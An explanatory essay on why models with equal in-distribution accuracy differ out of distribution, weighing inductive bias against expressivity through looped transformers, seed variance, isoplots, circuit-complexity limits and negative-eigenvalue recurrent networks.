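# Inductive bias versus expressivity in out-of-distribution generalisation

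## The question and the concepts it needs

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers on data from a different distribution than its training data. Such out-of-distribution (OOD) data might be longer inputs or new combinations of familiar facts. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training examples. Two models with the same accuracy on ID data can differ widely in accuracy on OOD data, and that difference needs an explanation.

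*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a very clear gap of this kind. Two models were trained to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10, such as add(square(double(2)), 1), which equals 7. Both were six-layer transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and they learned from the same pool of expressions. One model wrote all its working in a single text and read the whole text so far at every step. The other opened a fresh context for each subproblem and passed only the answer back. No training example had a working longer than 595 tokens (a token is a word, digit or symbol). On new expressions with workings between half that limit and the full limit, both models got 99.6% right. At one and a half to two times the limit, the model with separate contexts still got 99.6%, while the single-text model got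 14.2%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing a digit at random.

One explanation for such a gap is that the better model can compute more, because it has enough steps or memory for the long problems and the other does not. Another is that both models can compute the right rule, but training led only one of them to it. More computing power fixes the first problem but may not help with the second. In this case, Yang and colleagues proved that a transformer that reads the whole text can imitate one that reads separate contexts, using a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. The model that failed is therefore of the more powerful kind, which makes the first explanation hard to believe. The proof does not quite rule it out, because it concerns an idealised transformer and both real models had exactly six layers, with no extra layers for the imitation.

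### Classes, biases and shortcuts

An example with five numbers is enough to define most of the terms. A learner sees that 0 goes to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, and has to guess where 4 goes. The true rule adds one and wraps round at the end, so 4 goes to 0. The first four numbers are the ID data and the 4 is the OOD data. (The set-up is a small version of a task in Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, where the target is also a cycle with one point missing from training.)

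A model's hypothesis class is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights. Expressivity is how large or powerful that class is, regardless of which function training finds. The most expressive class here contains all 5⁵ = 3,125 functions from the five numbers to themselves. An ID-optimal solution is a function in the class with the lowest possible ID error, and there are usually many. This class has five, which all get the first four numbers right but map 4 to different values. A class has coverage if it contains a function that is right both ID and OOD. This class has coverage because one of the five correctly maps 4 to 0, but the learner can't determine from the data which of the five that is.

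Tom Mitchell defined inductive bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition and divide bias into representational and procedural types. These correspond roughly to restriction, which removes functions from the class, and preference, which ranks the ones that remain.

Suppose the learner may use only one-to-one functions, which never send two numbers to the same number. There are 120 of these, and the only one that fits the four examples is the right one. If the learner may instead use only functions that never decrease, there are 126, and the only one that fits wrongly sends 4 to 4. The two classes are almost the same size, but the learner is always right out of distribution with the first and always wrong with the second. Out-of-distribution performance therefore depends on which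 functions a class contains, and the size of the class is a poor predictor of it.

"Add one, but stop at the top" is a shortcut, meaning a rule that fits the training distribution but fails outside it. Yang and colleagues give an example closer to real practice. The task is to recognise strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, and the training data are all strings of up to four characters. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a learner can fit the data by listing them, but it will then reject 000111. This is a failure of length generalisation, the ability to be right on inputs longer than any in training. A simplicity bias, a preference for functions with a short description in the learner's own terms, can make this failure more likely, because a list of two strings may be shorter than a procedure for comparing blocks.

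Researchers disagree about whether restriction is ever necessary. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it is not. He compares degree-2 polynomials, a restricted class, with degree-15 polynomials that carry a penalty growing with the power of each term. The penalised class is large but has a preference, using high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. In his tests, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as both the degree-2 polynomial and the unpenalised degree-15 one on every problem and at every training set size. This is a good argument in distribution, where more data will correct a bad preference. Out of distribution, no such data arrive, and severe restriction has had some striking successes. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built a transformer with 280 learnable parameters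 and a built-in mechanism for tracking parentheses. After training on Boolean expressions of depth one and two, it evaluated deeper ones without error.

### Where serial steps come from

The kind of expressivity most at issue in this field is serial computation, in which steps must run one after another because each needs the previous result. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blanks depend only on the printed digits, so several people could fill them in at once. In a hard puzzle, each blank can be filled in only after another, so extra people do not help, even if the total work is the same.

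A transformer holds a vector for each token. In one layer, attention lets every position collect information from other positions, and then a small network transforms each position separately. All positions do this simultaneously, so a layer supplies a small, fixed number of serial steps however long the input is. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so more serial steps require more layers. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, describe how a transformer completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" by retrieving John Lennon in its earlier layers and Yoko Ono in its later ones. If a problem needs more steps as it grows, a fixed stack of layers will eventually be too short. Liu and colleagues point out that this argument depends on a widely held but unproved belief in complexity theory, that some problems solvable in reasonable time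 can't be solved quickly in parallel. They also note that it concerns the worst case, so a shallow model may still solve most of the instances that occur in practice.

A looped transformer applies the same block of k layers L times, which Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) write as (k⊗L) in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. Its effective depth, the number of layers a signal passes through with repeats included, is kL. Reusing weights across layers is called weight tying, and layers with separate weights are called untied. Two ordinary models make natural comparisons: (k⊗1), which has the same number of parameters, and (kL⊗1), which does the same amount of computation with L times the parameters. When Saunshi and colleagues trained models to sum as many as 32 three-digit numbers, a single layer got 0.0% of the 32-number sums right, the same layer looped twelve times got 99.6%, and twelve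 untied layers got 100.0%. These in-distribution scores reflect a difference in expressivity, because one pass through one layer is not enough to compute the sum.

With chain of thought (CoT), a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. It adds each new token to its input and runs through all its layers again to produce the next, so a hundred tokens take a hundred passes in series. Saunshi and colleagues describe CoT as a looped model that generates one token of thought per iteration. Unlike the number of layers in a fixed network, the number of passes can grow with the problem, which is why Liu and colleagues count both CoT and repeated layers among the methods that can solve inherently serial problems.

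### What a larger class can and cannot do

The standard in-distribution (ID) guarantee for a finite hypothesis class depends on the logarithm of the class's size, so a larger class weakens it only slightly. Yang and colleagues calculate that making the class a million times larger adds only about 20 to the logarithmic term. Models with very different classes can therefore easily perform equally well on ID data.

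Let F be a class and F′ a larger class that contains all of F, and suppose both reach zero ID error. Take any ID-optimal solution of F. It belongs to F′ as well, and its ID error is zero, which nothing in F′ can beat. So it is also an ID-optimal solution of F′. The ID-optimal solutions of F are thus a subset of those of F′, and since a maximum cannot fall and a minimum cannot rise when a set grows:

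- worst OOD error among the ID-optimal solutions of F′ ≥ worst among those of F
- best OOD error among the ID-optimal solutions of F′ ≤ best among those of F

The same reasoning also covers all functions with an ID error up to some nonzero limit, such as 0.4%, provided the limit is the same for both classes. It fails if F′ can reach a lower ID error than F, because the two sets of optimal solutions then have no function in common.

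In the five-number example, expanding the class from one-to-one functions to all functions raises the worst OOD error from 0 to 1 and leaves the best error at 0. Expanding it from never-decreasing functions to all functions lowers the best error from 1 to 0 and leaves the worst at 1. The class must be expressive enough to contain a function that is correct out of distribution, and inductive bias determines whether training selects that function.

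Kohli and colleagues compared a four-layer block looped twice with eight untied layers, on questions that required chaining two facts. The untied class contains the looped class, because an untied model whose last four layers have the same weights as its first four computes exactly what a looped model does. The looped model learned to combine facts that had never appeared in any combination during training. The untied model scored zero on questions that required this, however long it trained. Since it could have represented the looped model's solution, a lack of expressivity cannot explain its failure.

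Even within one hypothesis class, training may or may not find the function that extrapolates. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that, in repeated training runs on binary addition, some looped models stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths, while others with the same architecture collapsed soon after them. The standard deviation of OOD performance for looped models was 0.087 or 0.122, depending on how the number of loops was set. It was less than 0.01 for ordinary transformers, which degraded sharply outside the training range. Runs of the same architecture share a hypothesis class, so expressivity cannot explain the differences between them.

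Xue and colleagues conclude that increased expressivity alone cannot explain better OOD performance at the same ID performance. For nested classes this is correct in one sense, because every bad solution in the smaller class is also in the larger one and still fits the training data. Something besides size must therefore have steered training away from it.

As a rule for assigning credit, though, the claim is too strong when the smaller class lacks coverage. For example, two learners might both prefer a one-to-one function whenever one fits the examples. The first can use only never-decreasing functions, and it ends up wrong because no one-to-one function in its class fits. The second can use all functions and ends up right. Since their preference is the same, the second learner's larger class explains the gap. Length generalisation can produce this situation, because a model with a fixed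 number of serial steps may be right at every training length even though no function in its class is right at all lengths. Many real pairs of models are also not nested, since looping a block more often can remove functions from the class as well as add them, as Xue and colleagues show.

### A bound with the same trade-off

An older result from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models that learn on one distribution and work on another, puts both effects of class size into one inequality. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training distribution the source S and the other the target T. For every function h in a class H,

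ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on source and target. The divergence d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of functions in H, between how often the pair disagrees on S and how often it disagrees on T. The joint error λ is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single function in H achieves. (The published theorem estimates d from samples and adds a term for sampling error.)

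The proof compares h with h*, the function that achieves λ. If h is wrong on a target example, then either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on T. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on S by at most ½d. They can disagree on S only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate on S is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

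A larger class has more pairs of hypotheses, so d cannot decrease. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) illustrates how the same two datasets can have very different divergences for different classes. A larger class also has more candidates for h*, so λ cannot increase, and a small λ means the same thing as coverage.

Ben-David and colleagues treat problems with two labels, but the proof needs only rates of disagreement, so it also applies to the five numbers:

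| Class | Functions | ID-optimal | OOD error of these | Bound from whole class | Bound from ID-optimal functions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 3,125 | 5 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-to-one | 120 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Never decreasing | 126 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For a function that fits the training data, the bound from the whole class is at least 1 in all three rows, so it rules out no error rate. The divergence counts every pair of functions in the class, including pairs that fit none of the training data. For example, two one-to-one functions can agree on 4 and disagree on everything else. But the theorem holds for any set of functions, and if H contains only the ID-optimal solutions, the bound equals the worst OOD error in each row. The class that matters for attribution is therefore this much smaller one, which is only loosely related to the size of the architecture's full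 class.

### The order of tests

Most changes to a model alter several of these things together. More loops, for instance, mean more serial steps and also more weight tying at a given effective depth. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) makes this complaint about earlier work in which looped models beat models with equal computation: the tests were all in distribution and at the training depth, so it is unclear whether weight tying or extrapolation through extra iterations deserves the credit. An investigator can avoid the problem by working in this order:

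1. Match the two models on held-out ID data, and confirm over several training runs that they differ on OOD data.
2. Find out whether the weaker model's class contains a function that is right on both. If it does not, expressivity is part of the explanation.
3. Vary one factor at a time: serial steps in training, steps at test time, weight tying, what the model can read, what training prefers. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm* (2026) does this for weight tying, with effective depth fixed at 12.
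4. Credit the factor that opens or closes the gap while the others and the ID accuracy stay put.

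## Checking that two models match in distribution and differ outside it

Before explaining an OOD gap between two models, an investigator has to show that the gap exists and that no difference on ID data already accounts for it. The usual evidence that the models match on ID data is nearly equal held-out accuracy, but this can miss important differences because accuracy depends only on whether a model's top answer is right. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every ID question and another gives it 0.99. Both are 100% accurate, but their losses (the average of −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the right answer) are 0.51 and 0.01, and a small change in the inputs could cause errors in the first model but not the second.

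*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) reports Brier scores alongside accuracy, separately for ID, longer and OOD questions. The Brier score is the average squared distance between a model's probabilities and the actual outcomes. The looped models have better Brier scores than the single-pass ones even after temperature scaling, which rescales a model's confidence by one fitted number, so uniform overconfidence alone does not explain the advantage.

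### Matching loss throughout training

Loss is a finer-grained measure to match than accuracy. Language models are usually compared on log perplexity, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. But two models rarely finish training with exactly the same loss, and comparing them at one chosen loss covers only one moment of training.

An isoplot avoids both problems. The experimenter saves copies of each model, called checkpoints, throughout training and plots each one as a point, with ID loss on the horizontal axis and OOD score on the vertical axis. Each training run traces a curve. If the two models' curves coincide, any difference in their final OOD scores reflects a difference in ID loss. If one curve lies above the other, the models have different OOD scores at the same ID loss, and something other than ID fit must explain the difference.

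*On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2024) compares normal training with MIDAS, which starts with a shallow network and deepens it in stages by duplicating the middle block of layers. The finished network has the same depth as a normally trained one and each layer has its own weights, so the two have the same hypothesis class. They also trained on the same text in the same order. At two billion parameters, the MIDAS model's final loss was 1.929 and the baseline's was 1.926. They were about equally good at answering factual questions from memory (15.7% and 15.2%), but the MIDAS model solved 38.2% of math word problems and the baseline 27.1%. The paper also draws isoplots, which plot accuracy against pretraining loss, for one-billion-parameter models. The two models' curves nearly coincide for questions from memory and separate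 for math.

This comparison is about as clean as they get because the model with the better scores has slightly worse loss, so the difference in loss can't explain its higher scores. Both models have the same hypothesis class, which leaves inductive bias as the explanation. Saunshi and colleagues also drew isoplots for looped language models, which have worse perplexity than untied models and are hard to compare with them in any other way.

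Loss can no longer distinguish between models once it reaches its minimum. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial text from generators they knew exactly, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. A model's accuracy on downstream tasks kept rising with further training even after its loss had nearly reached that minimum. Larger models also did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss, although a larger network can always copy a smaller one by setting its extra weights to zero. Many of these tasks used text from the training distribution, so this is not purely an OOD result. On an isoplot, models with almost the same loss but different accuracy form a vertical line.

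The finding also points to a weakness of isoplots away from the floor. A slow learner takes more steps to reach a given loss, and the extra steps may themselves improve its OOD score. An isoplot is more convincing if it also gives the number of training steps at each point.

For ordinary language models, separate curves are unusual. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study what changes the relation between loss on general text and loss on benchmark questions. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially. Replacing a Llama transformer with a similar-sized Mamba model, which carries a running state instead of using attention, barely moved it. Anyone who finds separate curves should therefore first check that both models had the same training data. However, the benchmarks mostly tested common sense and general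 knowledge, so they may not reveal biases that matter for long serial computations.

### The gap between seeds

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is the classic demonstration of how much these choices matter. In each of 100 runs, the researchers took BERT, then a standard starting point for language tasks, and trained it further on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether one sentence implies the other. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 resulting models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI data.

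McCoy and colleagues then tested the 100 models on HANS, a dataset built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut that does well on MNLI is to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. It fails when "the doctor visited the lawyer" becomes "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would give 50%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about these models. Those that generalised and those that followed the shortcut lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them, so they had apparently learned different solutions rather than the same solution more or less well.

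D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that have equally good held-out ID performance but may behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples is a textbook epidemic model whose two unknowns are the daily rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give 0.2 and fit the early data equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%.

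D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

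Some of the spread in accuracy between runs may come from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences between the trained models by training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one task. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the underlying distribution. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its spread came from real differences between runs.

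The rule that follows is that a gap between architectures must exceed the gap between seeds. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, put this into a formula for comparing one run of model A with one run of model B:

(total standard error)² = (standard error from the test set)² + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations across seeds. If both are 1 point, seed variation alone gives the gap a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the gap must reach about 2.3 points for 95% confidence even with an infinite test set. Sanchez and colleagues found that a convincing gap had to be larger than 3 points in their simulations of medical imaging. With the 17-point deviation of the HANS swaps, the gap must be about 40 points between single runs, or 12.5 between averages of ten runs each. These figures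 assume roughly normal scores, which is doubtful when runs cluster around two different scores, so it is better to plot every run. Both architectures need repeated runs, because one may vary much more than the other, as looped models did on binary addition.

### Effective robustness and the trend line

Image classification researchers have a similar tool that uses many finished models instead of many checkpoints. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model that scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted test, but it also loses far more. To decide what drop is normal, they fitted a trend line to 78 standard ImageNet models. Effective robustness is a model's distance above that line:

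ρ = (OOD accuracy) − (OOD accuracy that the trend line predicts from ID accuracy)

The line is straight only if the axes stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. On the probit scale, which uses the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, the gap between 95% and 99% is nearly seven times as wide as the gap between 50% and 54%.

Across 204 models, Taori and colleagues found that changing the architecture gave little or no effective robustness, while larger and more diverse training data sometimes improved it. Several models trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above the line, but one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.23 points below it. A model with a positive ρ can also be worse overall. On a test of consistency across video frames, models trained to resist adversarial perturbations were on average 6.7 points above the line, yet for ResNet-50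 this training lowered accuracy on the test by an average of 8.5 points.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the result to more than 3,000 models and several other datasets. Changes in architecture, model size, training time and the amount of ID data mostly moved models along the line. But they found some datasets with no usable line. One was Camelyon17, where a model looks for tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from its training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95%. Averaging ten runs of each model did not remove the variation.

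Later work, starting with *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022), found that the line can even slope downwards on several datasets. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) attributes this to wrong labels combined with irrelevant features. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to check for a line without OOD labels, by measuring how often pairs of models agree with each other on ID data and on OOD data. These two agreement rates are strongly correlated when ID and OOD accuracy are strongly correlated across models, and weakly correlated when the accuracies are. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for predicting OOD accuracy fail when the data contain strong spurious correlations.

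Tests of length generalisation and state tracking look more like these exceptions than like ImageNet. A shortcut can fit the training lengths perfectly, in which case ID accuracy doesn't predict accuracy on longer inputs. Investigators then can't assume a trend line and have to rely on repeated runs and isoplots.

### Differences in the data a model needs

Two models that both reach perfect ID accuracy may have needed very different amounts of data to get there. *On the “Induction Bias” in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured this for state tracking, in which a model has to keep an up-to-date record of something as it reads. The main task was adding a sequence of numbers modulo m. The paper compared a six-layer transformer with two recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and carry forward only a state of fixed size. The recurrent networks were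 an LSTM and a dense state-space model (Dense-SSM), in which each input determines a matrix that multiplies the state.

For each setting, N* is the size of the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates, five seeds each) reached a validation loss below 0.0001. The table gives N* for addition modulo 5 with mixed lengths. A dash means that no run succeeded even with the largest training set.

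| Training target | Model | Lengths up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final sum only | Transformer | 2,600 | – | – | – |
| | LSTM | 387 | 707 | – | – |
| | Dense-SSM | 118 | 285 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| CoT: running sums after the whole input | Transformer | 148 | 1,100 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| | LSTM | 2,000 | 28,400 | 68,100 | 2,100,000 |
| | Dense-SSM | 1,500 | 19,500 | – | – |
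| Aligned: a running sum at each input | Transformer | 671 | 14,500 | 2,000,000 | – |
| | LSTM | 153 | 107 | 80 | 47 |
| | Dense-SSM | 24 | 17 | 10 | 10 |

With aligned running sums, longer sequences make the task much harder for the transformer and easier for the recurrent networks. Each extra number is another worked example of the step that a recurrent network repeats. A larger modulus increases the number of training examples every model needs. With aligned sums and lengths up to 10, going from modulo 2 to modulo 20 raised the number from 313 to about 191,000 for the transformer and from 4 to 934 for the LSTM. With CoT the ranking reverses, probably because a recurrent network has to recall the whole input from its fixed-size state before it can write the running sums. So even on this one task, which architecture has the better bias depends on whether the running sums are aligned or written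 as CoT.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also asked whether a model uses the same mechanism at different lengths. Let N*ₙ be the data needed to learn length n alone, and N*_joint the data needed to learn all lengths from 2 to L together. The sharing factor is

κ = (N*₂ + N*₃ + … + N*_L) / N*_joint

If examples of one length help with the others, learning all lengths together takes less data than learning them separately, and κ is above 1. For addition modulo 5 with L = 10, the LSTM had a κ of 21.09 with the final sum only, 1.03 with CoT and 4.10 with aligned sums. The transformer's values were 0.82, 0.28 and 1.12, in the same order. A κ of 0.28 means that one transformer for all nine lengths needed about 3.6 times as much data as nine separate transformers combined. The pattern was similar for composing permutations of five objects.

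The combinations with a high κ were also the ones that generalised to longer inputs. After training with aligned sums on lengths up to 10, the LSTM was fully accurate at length 20, while the transformer was at chance. Both can reach perfect ID accuracy in this setting. Their ID accuracies would differ clearly with 1,000 training examples but not with 20,000. An inductive bias can therefore be visible in distribution before accuracy saturates, and plotting ID accuracy against training set size is an easy way to look for it.

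The link between κ and length generalisation is only a correlation across a few models and formats. N* depends on the best of 15 runs, so it measures what a pipeline can achieve, not what it usually achieves. The dashes are harder to interpret than the numbers, because a transformer that never learned the task may be unable to express a suitable function or may have failed to find one.

### How the check goes wrong

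Choosing checkpoints by their OOD score can by itself create a gap between the models, especially if one model's score fluctuates more during training and so has more chance peaks to select. A drop in score on a fresh OOD sample is a sign of this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an extreme case in which most validation sets had only two examples from each rare group. Validation scores consistently overestimated test performance and sometimes favoured the wrong settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method is incomplete without a stated rule for selecting models.

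Selecting on ID data has a drawback too, because without further assumptions ID performance can't identify the best OOD model (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022, *Predicting is not Understanding*). But for attribution, a fair comparison matters more than finding the best model, so a single ID-based rule, fixed in advance for both models, is the safer choice.

An "OOD" test set may contain only harder ID examples. Then all runs tend to lose accuracy together and their ID scores still predict their order, whereas underspecification makes their accuracies on the set diverge. A set built from one model's mistakes produces a different pattern. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and Taori and colleagues found that the trend between ID accuracy and accuracy on this set bends sharply at exactly that model's ID accuracy. Weaker models were near chance on the set, and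 stronger ones improved steeply.

A gap in OOD performance between two models may come from unequal tuning, which takes a lot of compute to rule out. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented ordinary training carefully and tested it on seven datasets, it performed as well as the best methods designed for OOD generalisation. If a gap shrinks when the baseline gets the same search over settings, it was at least partly due to tuning. Giving both models identical settings doesn't solve the problem, because a learning rate that suits one may work very badly for the other.

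Ceiling effects are the problem most relevant to long computations. Suppose two models follow the same correct rule but make an error on 0.1% and 0.01% of steps. On ten-step training problems they score 99.0% and 99.9%, which looks like a match. On thousand-step problems they score 37% and 90%, only because there are more steps on which to make an error. Their ID error rates already differed tenfold, but the difference is easy to miss when both accuracies are near 100%. The arithmetic-expression experiment by Yang and colleagues avoids this problem. Its OOD problems were at most four times as long as the ID ones, so a constant error rate per step would have lowered accuracy only from 99.6% to about 98%, whereas the single-text model scored 14.2%.

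## Testing whether the weaker model could represent the right rule

After confirming an OOD gap, an investigator has to find out whether the weaker model's class has coverage, meaning that some setting of its weights is right both ID and OOD. The investigator can try to prove that no such weights exist, construct them directly, or train the weaker architecture on OOD data and see whether it succeeds.

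An impossibility theorem covers every setting of a model's weights, including settings that training would never reach. But most such theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, while experiments use inputs only up to some maximum length. So a model that cannot be correct at all lengths might still be able to be correct at every length in the test set.

Explicitly constructing weights that implement the right rule proves that the weaker model can represent it, provided that the constructed model has the same depth, width and number format as the real one. It does not show that training can find those weights. If nobody has found such a construction, the model may still be able to represent the rule.

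Training on OOD data has the advantage of using the real architecture. The training set should mix ID and OOD examples, because a model trained only on long inputs may get short ones wrong. One successful run out of many is enough, since the aim is only to show that suitable weights exist. If every run fails, that is only weak evidence that no such weights exist, because training may have missed them.

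### How circuits limit a transformer

Most impossibility theorems for transformers compare them with Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, or the number of steps it takes in series. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length n and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. The gates may take any number of inputs. Some are threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1, so a single gate can decide a majority vote among a million bits.

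A threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can. Attention averages over up to n positions, and such a circuit can add n numbers. The small network after attention handles one position at a time, so each layer needs only a fixed depth, and so does any fixed number of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) gave the original proof, for numbers with about log n bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to far higher precision than is practical. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved the same limit for Mamba and similar recurrent networks, even though these read their input in order.

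NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. It contains TC⁰. Some of its problems are NC¹-complete, which means very simple circuits can translate every other NC¹ problem into them. If TC⁰ contained one of these, it would contain all of NC¹. One NC¹-complete problem, from Merrill and colleagues, is to find where ball 5 ends up after a list of swaps between pairs of five balls. Tracking chess pieces and evaluating code can involve the same problem.

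A fixed-depth transformer therefore can't solve the ball problem at every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. Most researchers believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. The argument doesn't apply to parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, because parity is in TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a little extra depth is enough to escape the limit. A model can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, because the grouping does not affect the result. Eight swaps become four permutations, then two, then one, which takes three rounds (log₂ 8) instead of eight steps. Their construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n updates, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. It works for every regular language, meaning every yes-or-no problem that a machine with finitely many states can solve in one pass over the input.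 A looped version uses the same weights at all lengths and repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times.

Graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path links two nodes, has a similar solution. A path of at most eight edges links i to j if some node k has a path of at most four edges from i and another to j. Each round doubles the distance covered, and 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers are enough for n nodes. Connectivity is at least as hard as the problems in NC¹, so the same conjecture implies that no fixed-depth transformer can solve it for graphs of every size.

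These formulas show why a theorem about all lengths may be irrelevant to a particular experiment. By the first formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 updates and 80 layers for 262,144. If a 32-layer model fails at 50 updates, the limits of TC⁰ are probably not the reason.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on 100 million sequences of permutations of five objects, with lengths up to 1,024. For each depth, they recorded the longest position at which the best run was still at least 95% accurate. On their fitted line, this position is about 23 for 6 layers and about 310 for 24 layers, and it doubles with every 4.8 additional layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer model adds only about seven positions. All these models saw long sequences in training, so the shallow ones did not fail for lack of examples, and depth is the likely cause. The construction guarantees only 16 updates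 with 24 layers, far fewer than the trained models achieved. A model may therefore have coverage even if it is too small for any known construction.

### Parity and negative eigenvalues

Expressivity does explain the gap in one case involving linear recurrent networks. Such a network updates its state h at each token x by the rule h_t = A(x_t)h_{t−1} + B(x_t). The eigenvalues of the matrix A are the factors by which it multiplies the state along particular directions. If the state is a single number, A is a single multiplier a, which is its only eigenvalue. The standard versions of Mamba and of DeltaNet, a network whose matrices also mix the components of the state, keep all eigenvalues between 0 and 1.

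Parity needs only two states, even and odd, which a single number h can store as 0 and 1. The state starts at 0. When the network reads a 0, it uses a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves h unchanged. When it reads a 1, it uses a = −1 and b = 1, which changes h to 1 − h. The input 1111 gives the states 1, 0, 1, 0, and the same rule works for inputs of any length.

Without a negative multiplier, the state cannot alternate. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the same input gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and the steps keep shrinking until consecutive states round to the same number. With a = 1 and b = 1, the state grows as 1, 2, 3, 4 and eventually needs more bits than the computer has. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that a linear recurrent network with finite precision and only nonnegative real eigenvalues cannot solve parity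 at all lengths, however many layers it has. The proof does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

Their fix replaces a factor s between 0 and 1 with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. This adds no computational overhead. They trained on lengths 3 to 40 and tested on lengths 40 to 256. In the table, 0 is the score for guessing, 1 is perfect, and each figure is the best of three runs.

| Task | Mamba, 0 to 1 | Mamba, −1 to 1 | DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | DeltaNet, −1 to 1 |
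|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.017 | 1.000 |
| Modular arithmetic without brackets | 0.095 | 0.241 | 0.314 | 0.971 |
| Modular arithmetic with brackets | 0.123 | 0.116 | 0.194 | 0.260 |

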